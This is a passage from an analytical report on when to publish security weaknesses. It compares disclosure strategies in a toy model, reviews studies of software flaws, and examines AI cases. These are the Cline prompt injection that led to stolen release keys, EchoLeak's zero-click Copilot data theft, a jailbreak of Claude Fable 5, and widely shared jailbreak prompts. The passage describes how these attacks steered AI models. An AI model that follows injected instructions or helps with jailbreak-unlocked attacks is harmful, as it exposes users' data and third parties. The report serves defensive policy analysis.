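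The contrast with software has weakened, because software repairs can be incomplete too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models repair software flaws. After a repair had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. This isn't a general failure rate for software repairs, because the intervals weren't independent and the repairs were AI-made. Still, the result shows that stopping the known attack is a poor test of whether the flaw is gone.

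A complete fix can also take years to spread. SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, has a reliable fix. Yet David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, years after people had described the problem in the 1990s.

Shevlane and Dafoe were right that the usual case for publishing software flaws doesn't automatically apply to AI. But the effect of publication depends less on whether the weakness is in an AI system than on whether attackers already know about it and whether a good fix can reach users.

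### A simple model

A rough calculation shows how much those conditions matter:

attack opportunities per month = would-be attackers × share who know the method × share of users still exposed

One opportunity means one attacker knows the method for one month while every user is exposed. If only half the users are exposed, that month counts as half an opportunity. The numbers below are invented. They can be used to compare choices, but they don't measure the danger of any real weakness.

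Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers over a 24-month period, and publication raises the share who know the method from 2% to 50%. There is evidence for the direction of this change, but not its size. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure of software flaws than after limited disclosure.

If the finder stays silent and nobody repairs the weakness, two attackers can use it against every user for 24 months, which gives 48 opportunities, counting one per attacker per month.

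If the finder publishes immediately, 50 attackers can use the weakness against every user in the first month, which counts as 50 opportunities. The developer then releases a repair, but 10% of users never install it, so 5 opportunities remain in each of the other 23 months. The total is 50 + (23 × 5) = 165 opportunities.

Under coordinated disclosure, the developer needs three months to fix the weakness. Two attackers know the method during that time, which gives 6 opportunities. Publication then raises the number of attackers who know it to 50, but the publicity leads all but 2% of users to update. This adds 1 opportunity a month for 21 months, for a total of 27.

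The developer could also release the same repair without saying what it is for. The method stays obscure, but 60% of users see no reason to update. The total is 6 + (21 × 1.2), or about 31.

The second column of results repeats the calculation for a weakness that 40% of attackers knew from the start:

| Choice | 2% knew beforehand | 40% knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, no repair | 48 | 960 |
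| Immediate publication, repair after one month | 165 | 165 |
| Private report, repair at month three, then publication | 27 | 141 |
| The same repair, kept quiet | 31 | 624 |

Immediate publication is the worst choice for the obscure weakness but far better than silence for the widely known one. The total for immediate publication is the same in both columns because half the attackers know the method after publication in either case.

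Coordinated disclosure has the lowest total in both columns, but a slower repair could change that. When 40% of attackers already know the method, the three-month wait accounts for 120 of the 141 opportunities. If the repair took four months, the total would be 180 and immediate publication would be better. This comparison depends on the model's assumption that publication would produce a repair within a month.

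For the obscure weakness, the result depends on the publicity. If 10% of users remained exposed after coordinated disclosure, as they do after immediate publication, the total would rise from 27 to 111. Quiet repair and silence would then both have been safer than coordinated disclosure.

Once the repair is out, announcing an obscure weakness produces a lower monthly total than repairing it quietly only if 50% × the share still exposed is less than 2% × 60%. The announcement therefore has to bring the exposed share down from 60% to below 2.4%. When 40% of attackers already know the method, bringing it below 48% is enough. Whether publishing lowers risk depends on how many attackers already know the weakness and on whether publicity gets people to repair it and update.

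Attackers may also learn of a weakness from a quiet repair. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers studied repairs to discover the flaws behind them, and Silvanovich now expects them to do so almost at once. If half the attackers learn the method this way and 60% of users see no reason to update, the total for the obscure weakness rises from 31 to 636, worse than any other choice in that column.

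This danger mainly affects programs that people install themselves. If a developer fully fixes a weakness in a chatbot that runs on its own servers, none of that chatbot's users remain exposed. Publishing the weakness would then not endanger them, though it could still endanger users of another company's chatbot that has the same weakness.

### Weaknesses that nobody can repair

If no repair is possible and users carry on as before, they all remain exposed for the whole period. Publication then gives attackers 50 × 24 = 1,200 opportunities, however many of them knew about the weakness beforehand. That is 25 times the original 48 for the obscure weakness, and a quarter more than the original 960 for the widely known one.

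Publication can still reduce the risk if it makes users careful. For the obscure weakness, 96% of users would have to protect themselves just to bring the total back to 48, while for the widely known one, 20% would be enough to bring it back to 960. It is therefore much easier to justify warning people about a weakness that many attackers already use, even if users get nothing beyond the warning.

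Operators can give users some protection without a better model. David C recommends designing a system on the assumption that someone will eventually trick its language model. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to any tool that its owner wouldn't give a stranger. Ordinary code should enforce the limit, because an attacker can persuade the model to ignore it. An operator who can't accept the remaining risk may have to do without a language model.

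Operators can do all this without the wording of a particular attack, as long as they know that prompt injection exists and what it can lead to. A finder can sometimes warn them while withholding the details that would help an attacker most. Shevlane and Dafoe add that leaving out code and tools mainly holds back less capable attackers, and that others may later supply them. Schneier's example suggests that attackers can also learn more from vague warnings than they used to.

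Warnings are less useful to people who have no good way to act on them. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that letting users "decide for themselves" doesn't empower them when every option is bad. An office worker whose employer requires them to use an AI assistant can't redesign it and may not be allowed to switch it off.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats all attacks as equally harmful. Rescorla thought people who exploit a flaw privately tend to choose more valuable targets, so 48 opportunities under silence could lead to more damage than 48 after publication. The model also leaves out what users do while they wait for a repair. If half of them switched off the affected feature for the first month after immediate publication, the total would fall from 165 to 140.

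The model leaves out the loss to customers who relied on the system, so withdrawing it altogether would bring the total to zero and count as a complete success. The model also omits deterrence, although publication may put off some attackers who now expect defenders to be watching for them.

The two-year limit favours silence about weaknesses that seem impossible to repair. Publishing such a weakness can bring in more people to work on a remedy, but the benefit may take longer than two years to appear. If everyone who knows about the weakness keeps quiet, few people have a reason to look for a remedy.

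A 30-day deadline protects users only if the developer can meet it, which depends partly on how many other flaws are waiting. In the model, a repair takes the same time however many there are. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) instead models an organisation with a limited capacity for repairs. It finds that discovering flaws faster isn't enough to make the organisation safer, because once reports arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the queue keeps growing.

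The people choosing between these options may not want the lowest total. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire argued that organisations also consider how disclosure affects their position against competitors. A developer who fears losing customers might prefer silence (48 opportunities) to coordinated disclosure (27), because its users would bear most of the harm from the additional attacks.

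## What do the records of software flaws show?

Attacks on ordinary software generally rise after a flaw is published, but estimates of the increase vary enormously. To judge whether publication raises the risk, it also helps to know how often attackers would have found the flaw without help. Researchers have tried to measure both, using records that go back to the early 2000s.

### Attacks on decoy computers

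Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Nobody does real work on a honeypot, so attacks are easy to tell from ordinary traffic. The team picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and looked for attempts to exploit them during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003.

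They classed each flaw in each period as secret, published without a repair, or repaired. They then estimated the effect of publication and repair in three ways, measured in attacks per computer per day:

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Repairing a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes between periods | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| A statistical model that allows for differences between flaws | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
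| A model that also allows for time since publication and repair | Sharp rise, then a slow decline | Sharp fall, then a slow rise |

All three methods link publication to more attacks, but their results differ on whether a repair helps. Attackers in this sample seem to have learned from repairs. When a flaw and its repair were published together, the first attack came an average of 16 days later, compared with 40 days when there was no repair.

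The sizes of these effects are unreliable. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and the number of secret flaws shrank from 38 to 5 during the study. The first two periods contributed most to the figure of 0.74, mainly because attacks on secret flaws fell from 2.38 a day to 0.11, while attacks on published flaws rose only from 0.22 to 0.53. The third method predicts about 35 attacks per computer per day a year after publication, but published flaws attracted an average of 0.45. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and attackers often use secret flaws in this way.

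### Attacks before anyone announced the flaw

A zero-day attack exploits an undisclosed flaw. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for past zero-day attacks in the security company Symantec's records of programs downloaded by customers on 11 million Windows computers. They started with flaws that were already public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the records for the first time each file appeared.

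"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest had lasted 30 months. These durations are probably underestimates, because the study's download history began only in February 2008. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied.

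Bilge and Dumitras found that the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 after disclosure. This is the most dramatic figure in the literature on disclosure, but it compares two different measurements. They counted downloads of malicious programs before disclosure and detections by Symantec's antivirus software afterwards. The software could recognise an attack only once Symantec knew what to look for. The ratio also depends heavily on the number of attacks before disclosure, since a flaw that attackers had used against three computers would show a 100,000-fold rise after 300,000 detections.

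Some of the rise is surely real, since the number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws also jumped. Bilge and Dumitras attribute that jump mainly to criminals building proven exploits (working attack code) into other malware. But the 312-day average describes the attacks that were easiest to trace, because the study's method missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported, often because the malicious code was inside a document or changed with each copy.

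Attackers may also speed up their attacks when they expect disclosure. In 2011, the file that attackers used to break into the security company RSA went to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public. Bilge and Dumitras interpret this as an attempt to use the flaw as much as possible while it was still secret.

These comparisons are between public and secret flaws, but a finder often has to choose between ways of going public. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total number of attacks was about the same, but they came earlier and over a shorter period. Earlier attacks can do more damage because fewer users have installed the repair by then.

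### How often do two people find the same flaw?

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND Corporation researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private group of exploit developers, whose collection outsiders almost never see. The researchers checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. In a typical year, outsiders found 5.76% of the flaws still secret in the collection. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

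Ablon and Bogart also estimated that a quarter of flaws became public within 1.51 years of the group's finding them, which implies a rate of about 17% a year for a new flaw (1 − 0.75^(1/1.51)). The yearly figure of 5.76% is probably lower because it includes older flaws that had already stayed secret for a long time, so the 17% is more relevant to someone who has just found a flaw. The 1.51-year estimate rests on only 127 exploits, and leaves out flaws in abandoned products and flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code for other reasons.

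Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports in developers' own records. They considered almost exclusively flaws of high or critical severity, and counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same flaw:

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a duplicate report | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android phone system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
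| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption software | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. After three months, the rediscovery rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, at least ten times RAND's figure over about the same length of time.

Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled private group already knew about. Those flaws had to be useful for breaking into computers. Herr and colleagues instead measured how often any two parties told a developer about the same flaw. Many of those parties were searching the same popular products, often with similar automated tools, and developers' rewards encouraged them to report what they found. One of the two parties could be Google's own testing system. Automated tools tend to find different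 flaws than experts find by hand, which may explain why outsiders were slow to find the private group's flaws.

Both teams' counts miss some rediscoveries. People rarely report a flaw once its repair is public, so Herr and colleagues could see only rediscoveries reported before then. Developers also fail to record some duplicates. Two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one. Other errors push the rate up. The first version of *Taking Stock* gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing system generated automatically. Researchers also follow each other's work, so two reports may not be independent.

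Rescorla argues that disclosure is worthwhile only if attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, so the choice of rediscovery rate makes a large difference. At RAND's 5.76%, private attacks would have to do at least 16 times as much damage as public ones to justify disclosure. At Android's 21.9%, 3.6 times would be enough. A figure closer to Android's suits someone who uses common tools to find a flaw in a popular product, while RAND's is more relevant to an intelligence agency with specialised skills.

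### The attacks nobody records

Most researchers can study a flaw only after it becomes public. All of Arora's "secret" flaws were later published, and Bilge and Dumitras began with a list of disclosed flaws. Both studies therefore miss any flaw that criminals exploit without anyone ever noticing, which makes secrecy look safer than it is.

The same gap can also make secrecy look more dangerous, because the missing flaws include secret ones that may never attract an attack. When Ablon and Bogart checked their collection, about 38% of the flaws were still unknown to the public. A study that began with published flaws would have missed all of these, whether or not anyone was using them.

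Suppose there are 100 secret flaws and attackers are using 20 of them. Investigators detect attacks on 10 of those 20 and publish those flaws, and researchers publish another 10 that nobody has attacked. Someone who studied only the 20 published flaws would conclude that attackers had been using half of all secret flaws, when the true share was a fifth. They would also miss half of the flaws under attack. The size of each error depends on how flaws become public, which the attack records don't show.

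Rediscovery rates have a similar limit. If a criminal group finds a flaw from RAND's collection and keeps it secret, Ablon and Bogart would still count the flaw as undiscovered. The chance that somebody else knows about a secret flaw is therefore higher, by an unknown amount, than the chance that somebody publishes it.

### What changes when AI finds the flaws

The older studies suggest that defenders usually had days or weeks before attacks began. Bilge and Dumitras found that, of the flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers later exploited, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure. The private group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit for a flaw, and finished nearly a third of its exploits within a week.

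People wrote those exploits without today's AI, so the figures are a poor guide to how long a finder can safely wait in 2026. Silvanovich's assumption that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its fix appears is a more cautious basis for planning, although it is a judgement, not a measured average.

AI also lets more people find flaws. In April 2026, Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, described a flood of reports from researchers using language models (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). Stanley asked other members of oss-security, a mailing list for open-source software, what this meant for embargoes, which are agreed periods of secrecy while developers prepare a repair. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find these flaws too, and to stop handling them in secret.

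Bachmeyer (2026) agreed, arguing that if a well-meaning researcher can find a bug with a model, so can a criminal. Bachmeyer's rule was that flaws found with a language model "should be considered already publicly known". Dahlman (2026) objected that the cost of the search matters. Others can easily find a flaw that someone found with a small model on a home computer, but they may not easily find one that takes Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Some of Stanley's colleagues similarly said that with enough time and money, somebody can find any flaw.

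The participants offered no measurements of how often AI tools rediscover each other's flaws. The rate depends on how many flaws there are and whether the tools tend to find the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each team finds 50 of them at random. The chance that a second team finds a particular flaw is only 5%, but the chance that at least one of ten other teams finds it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If all the teams use the same model, and the 50 flaws it finds tend to come from the same 100 easy ones, one other team has about a 50% chance of finding a particular easy flaw.

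Bachmeyer's rule is therefore sensible for cheap searches with widely available models. It does not apply to every flaw that AI helps to find, though it will apply to more of them as costs fall. A finder could test the rule by having several people search the same code with the same model and counting how often they report the same flaw.

Stanley also worried that a model might learn a secret flaw from one user's questions and reveal it to another. Colleagues replied that some business contracts forbid this, and that new data took about six months to reach a public model, longer than the projects' 90-day limit on embargoes. Bachmeyer thought a more immediate danger was that criminals would break into AI services to read what developers had typed, and advised those working under an embargo to use only models that run on their own computers.

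Maintainers of open-source projects, who often have to write the repairs, had practical reasons for both shortening and keeping embargoes. Stanley reported that the number of cases was causing accidental leaks before repairs were ready. Stanley argued that handling reports in public would let more people help and let developers use online AI tools without breaking an embargo. Dahlman replied that dropping embargoes wouldn't reduce the work or get repairs written, but would interrupt maintainers more often, a disruption they should save for real emergencies.

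AI may also relieve some of the pressure. Walton (2026) pointed to Anthropic's suggestions that models could check reports, remove duplicates and draft repairs. Walton warned that a project relying on this needs thorough tests, because people may not review all of the work closely. Stanley eventually favoured avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary and being careful with shared AI services during an embargo, a more modest position than the original proposal.

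### Which results carry over to AI models

Publishing a working attack on an AI model probably leads to more attacks, as it did with software, because more people learn how to carry it out. An increase of 100,000-fold is much less likely, because that figure came partly from malware that copied itself or reused the same code on many computers. An attack on an AI model could spread in a similar way if criminals automated it, but many attacks require a person to set up each attempt. For example, the players who trapped KataGo's rings by hand had to do so again in every game.

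Attacks on AI models can also go unseen, depending on where the model runs. A developer that keeps records of its chatbot's conversations could search them for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack, much as Bilge and Dumitras searched old downloads, but outsiders can't. If people download a model and run it at home, there may be no central record to search.

Repairs to AI models may reveal less about a weakness than repairs to ordinary software. An attacker can often compare the old and new versions of a program and find the lines that changed. Retraining a model can change millions of numbers at once, and those changes may not clearly reveal the weakness. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the attacker can't see the numbers. But anyone who already knows an attack can try it on the new version and look for a variation that still works.

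Rediscovery rates for software flaws don't carry over to AI models, because calculating them requires a clear way to decide whether two people have found the same flaw. In software, people can often trace two reports to the same faulty lines of code. A weakness in an AI model has no such location, so a developer could get very different rediscovery rates from the same reports by grouping them differently. For example, if every attack on a large ring of stones counts as the same weakness in the Go program KataGo, people have rediscovered it many times, but if each size and shape of ring counts as a separate weakness, they may seldom have found the same one twice.

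## What followed when weaknesses in language models were published?

The evidence on language models consists mostly of individual cases, not long records of attacks like those for ordinary software. Two of the best-documented cases, in the coding tool Cline and the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved prompt injection, which mainly endangers a product's own users. The evidence on jailbreaks, which mainly endanger people other than the product's users, includes the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and a study of jailbreak prompts shared online in 2022 and 2023.

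### Cline: an ignored report and a stolen key

Cline is an open-source AI tool that helps programmers write code. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI assistant, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports on Cline's public project page. Anyone with an account on the site could file a report. Someone who tricked the assistant could then steal the digital keys that Cline used to publish new versions and release their own software as an official update.

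The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days and reported it privately on 1 January. The dates below come from Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and an outside investigation, Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the weakness to Cline through the project page's private channel and by email |
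| 8 and 18 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, then messages the chief executive, and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown person attacks Cline's assistant |
| 7 February | Khan's last email gets only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes. Cline removes the assistant within 30 minutes and begins replacing its keys |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline keys, and Khan tells Cline |
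| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old keys |
| 17 February | Someone uses a key that Cline had failed to revoke to publish an unauthorised version, which stays up for about eight hours |

When people installed or updated to the unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, it also put an AI agent called OpenClaw on their computers without their permission. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be smaller, since automated systems also download software and one person can download it more than once.

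Cline described the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and, Cline says, the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data. Bargury disagreed and considered the breach as severe as a breach can be. Both views are reasonable, because Cline was describing the harm that occurred, while Bargury was considering what the attacker could have done, such as using the same key to deliver a program that stole passwords.

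### Did Khan's post cause the attack?

Bargury recovered a deleted problem report showing that someone had attacked the assistant on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. The unauthorised version appeared eight days after the post, which makes publication look like the cause. *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company Snyk, describes the post first and the unauthorised version second.

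Even so, the attacker seems to have learned the method from Khan. Khan had tested the weakness on a separate, public copy of Cline's project, and the text used in the January attack closely resembled those tests. In a note that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Khan stresses that no testing took place on Cline's own project. Using a copy was a sensible way to avoid harming Cline, but it left the method where a stranger could find it while Khan was still trying to reach the company.

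Some of this account is inference. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Bargury believes the attacker was probably hunting for bugs, not running a criminal campaign. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's records from 31 January to 3 February but couldn't be sure how the intruder had got in. The person who published the unauthorised version in February may not be the January attacker. However, Cline removed the assistant within half an hour of the post, so a reader of the post would have had very little time to steal a key.

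Publication probably limited the damage. Cline had left the report unaddressed for 39 days, and Khan's post got it to act within minutes. Cline replaced the keys for the two online stores that distribute its editor extension, which Khan says millions of developers have installed. The anonymous person who wrote to Khan claimed to also have a working key for one of those stores. If that was true, an attacker could have reached far more people had Khan stayed silent.

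The post also led to a warning that Cline could have used, the anonymous message that arrived the next day and that Khan passed on. Cline had deleted the wrong key. It then checked a management page, saw no active keys and concluded that it had finished. It later told Khan, "You were right, and we should have investigated that more carefully".

An ordinary disclosure deadline would not have prevented the January attack. The 30-day limit that Google's Project Zero plans to adopt in 2028 would have expired on 31 January, three days after the attack, and CERT/CC's 45-day limit on 15 February. Cline could have prevented the attack by acting on the report at any time in the first 27 days. It has since begun to set up a formal process for handling such reports.

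### EchoLeak: a repair before publication

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found a way to steal confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. An outsider only had to email an employee of the target company. If the employee later asked Copilot a question about their work, the assistant could send private information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

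Aim Labs told Microsoft about the weakness privately that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the repair in May and that Aim Labs published its findings, under the name EchoLeak, on 11 June. Microsoft issued a notice the same day and classified the weakness as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to install anything because Microsoft made the repair on its own servers.

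Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak weakness, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the case as "a coordinated disclosure that prevented harm". Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, but Reddy and Gujral also call it a real-world exploit, meaning that it worked against a product in use.

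By June, publishing the method could endanger Copilot's customers only if the repair was incomplete. The months before May are harder to judge. An employee whose data leaked would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody stole data. Microsoft's own records are better evidence, but outsiders can't examine them.

It is also unclear how likely someone else was to find the weakness during that time. On the day it was published, Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. An attacker who had followed those cases would have had good reason to try something similar on Copilot. But the attack took considerable skill, because Aim Labs had to get past several of Microsoft's defences.

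Silence therefore exposed customers to some risk that they could not weigh themselves. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included options to restrict Copilot's use of messages from outside a company. Such a restriction makes the assistant less useful, since it may ignore relevant emails. A law firm with very sensitive files might still have chosen it in January if Microsoft had offered it with a vague warning. But the warning might also have prompted attackers to look for the weakness. Since there are no known victims, it is hard to argue that Microsoft and Aim Labs were wrong to stay silent.

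The June publication could still affect users of other products. Infosecurity Magazine describes the underlying design flaws as typical of assistants that look up a company's documents to answer questions. Other developers could use the report to check their own assistants, and attackers could use it to look for assistants that still had the flaws.

### Claude Fable 5: a private report and a public shutdown

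Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair software flaws.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

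The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Kahn (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available.

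The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that the government had let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again a few days earlier. Fable's customers had access to the model for about three days before losing it for almost three weeks.

No one had published the jailbreak when the government acted. The people who found it had told the developer and the authorities, as advocates of coordinated disclosure might recommend, and the government's response made the jailbreak's existence international news. A private report can therefore lead to users losing a service, just as a public one can.

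### How serious was the Fable jailbreak?

FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports officials saying that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed nothing special. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it, including Anthropic's small, older Claude Haiku 4.5.

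Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, gave it some support. She read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given her the report, but she was judging the document itself, whereas the officials who described a much graver danger gave the press no technical evidence for it. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic's account is more convincing.

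The order may also have had causes other than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government and Anthropic had also been disputing military use of Anthropic's models for months. Officials told FOX Business that the company had dismissed their concerns, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. A similar jailbreak reported in the model of a developer on better terms with the government might have been fixed quietly.

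Neither side described an attack that used the jailbreak, so any benefit to third parties is hypothetical. The harm is much clearer. Fable's customers lost a model they had begun to use, and the organisations with Mythos lost a tool for repairing software, even though Amazon's jailbreak was of Fable. If Anthropic's tests were right, attackers lost almost nothing, because they could have got the same help elsewhere.

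Anthropic responded by adding a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to a weaker model, so the jailbreak continued to affect customers after the service came back.

### Rating a jailbreak

After the shutdown, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores four things:

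- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker can learn of it

A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score on the last point, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its rating if nothing else changes.

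Publishing the information that a jailbreak unlocks makes the jailbreak less severe. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover it before other tools could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

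By the same rule, Amazon's jailbreak would get the lowest rating if Anthropic's tests were right. Anthropic drafted the scale after losing an argument about this point, so it isn't surprising that the scale favours its side. The first question on the list is still sensible, and Shevlane and Dafoe had proposed much the same test in 2020.

### Jailbreak prompts that stayed online

Many people who invent jailbreaks share them openly and never report them to a developer. For *Do Anything Now* (2023, later extended), Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts that circulated between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 131 communities behind them. Over that year, sharing moved increasingly from online communities to websites that collect prompts, and 28 user accounts kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

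The team then tested the safeguards of six popular models with 107,250 questions on 13 forbidden subjects. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

OpenAI could have found that prompt as easily as anyone else. Eight months of publicity had not led to a lasting repair, which is evidence against assuming that developers will fix whatever becomes public. This evidence is limited, because a prompt can stay on a website after it stops working, and one successful test doesn't show that it worked the whole time. A forbidden answer also doesn't necessarily cause harm, since some answers are wrong and others only repeat what a search engine would find.

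Such prompts also show that a method can become better known after it is public. If someone copies a prompt from a small chat group to a searchable website, anyone looking for one can find it, so reposting an old prompt may add risk. Reporting it to the developer adds almost no risk and may alert them that it still works.

The models in that study are long out of date, so its figures are only of historical interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave provide a more recent but different measurement. The universal jailbreaks that one of them found in leading models were combinations of simple techniques that were already public. This suggests that old techniques can remain useful after developers have blocked particular prompts, because attackers can combine them in new ways, though it doesn't show how long any one prompt keeps working today. Such jailbreaks were found in only two of the four models,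 so developers may differ considerably in how well they defend against public techniques.

### Selective reporting and the missing comparison

These cases can't show how often publication leads to an attack because, as with software flaws, many other cases never become public. Weaknesses tend to become public when a finder wants credit, a developer wants to announce a fix, or an attack becomes too visible to hide.

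0DIN is a service that collects reports of jailbreaks and sells early access to them. Its *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so outsiders can read about 11% of the total. The ten public reports at the top of the list are all rated "low" severity. If the hidden reports are more serious, someone who studied only the public ones would underestimate the danger, but the count doesn't show whether they are. Other organisations may publish a larger or smaller share.

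There is also no comparison group. Cline's users received an unauthorised program and Copilot's users apparently came to no harm, but it would be a mistake to credit the better outcome entirely to delaying publication until a repair was ready. Microsoft had an established team for handling security reports and could repair Copilot on its own servers. Cline left Khan's report unanswered and had to replace keys that someone had already stolen.

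A developer could run a fairer test by taking jailbreaks it had already repaired, publishing a randomly chosen half, and delaying publication of the rest by six months. It could check its records to see whether people tried the published ones more often and whether they found variations that still worked. The results would apply only to that developer's models and wouldn't measure harm elsewhere, but they would separate the effect of publication from differences between companies.

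### Who can act on a warning

On 9 February, Khan publicly advised Cline users to turn off automatic updates and stay on a version known to be safe until Cline had dealt with the problem. Anyone who did so through 17 February avoided the unauthorised version. But Cline had assured Khan on 11 February that its users needed to take no action. A user who followed Khan's advice and trusted that assurance could have resumed updating too soon and received OpenClaw.

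Warning a chatbot's customers about a jailbreak does not protect a pensioner who receives a fraudulent email that the chatbot wrote. Third parties like the pensioner cannot change a setting or stop using the product, so they depend on the developer or on others who can protect them, such as a bank that can delay a suspicious payment.

The two groups also have different influence over the developer. Customers exposed to prompt injection want a repair and can leave if they don't get one. Repairing a jailbreak may inconvenience customers while mostly benefiting strangers, as happened when the new filter began to block harmless requests from Fable's users. A developer that listens only to its customers therefore has less reason to repair jailbreaks, and public pressure may be needed to get them repaired.

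Someone who finds a jailbreak can apply that pressure by announcing what kind of harm the model will assist with and how reliably, without publishing the prompt. Publishing the full method before the weakness is fixed is harder to justify for a jailbreak than for prompt injection, because the people at risk from prompt injection can sometimes switch off the affected feature.

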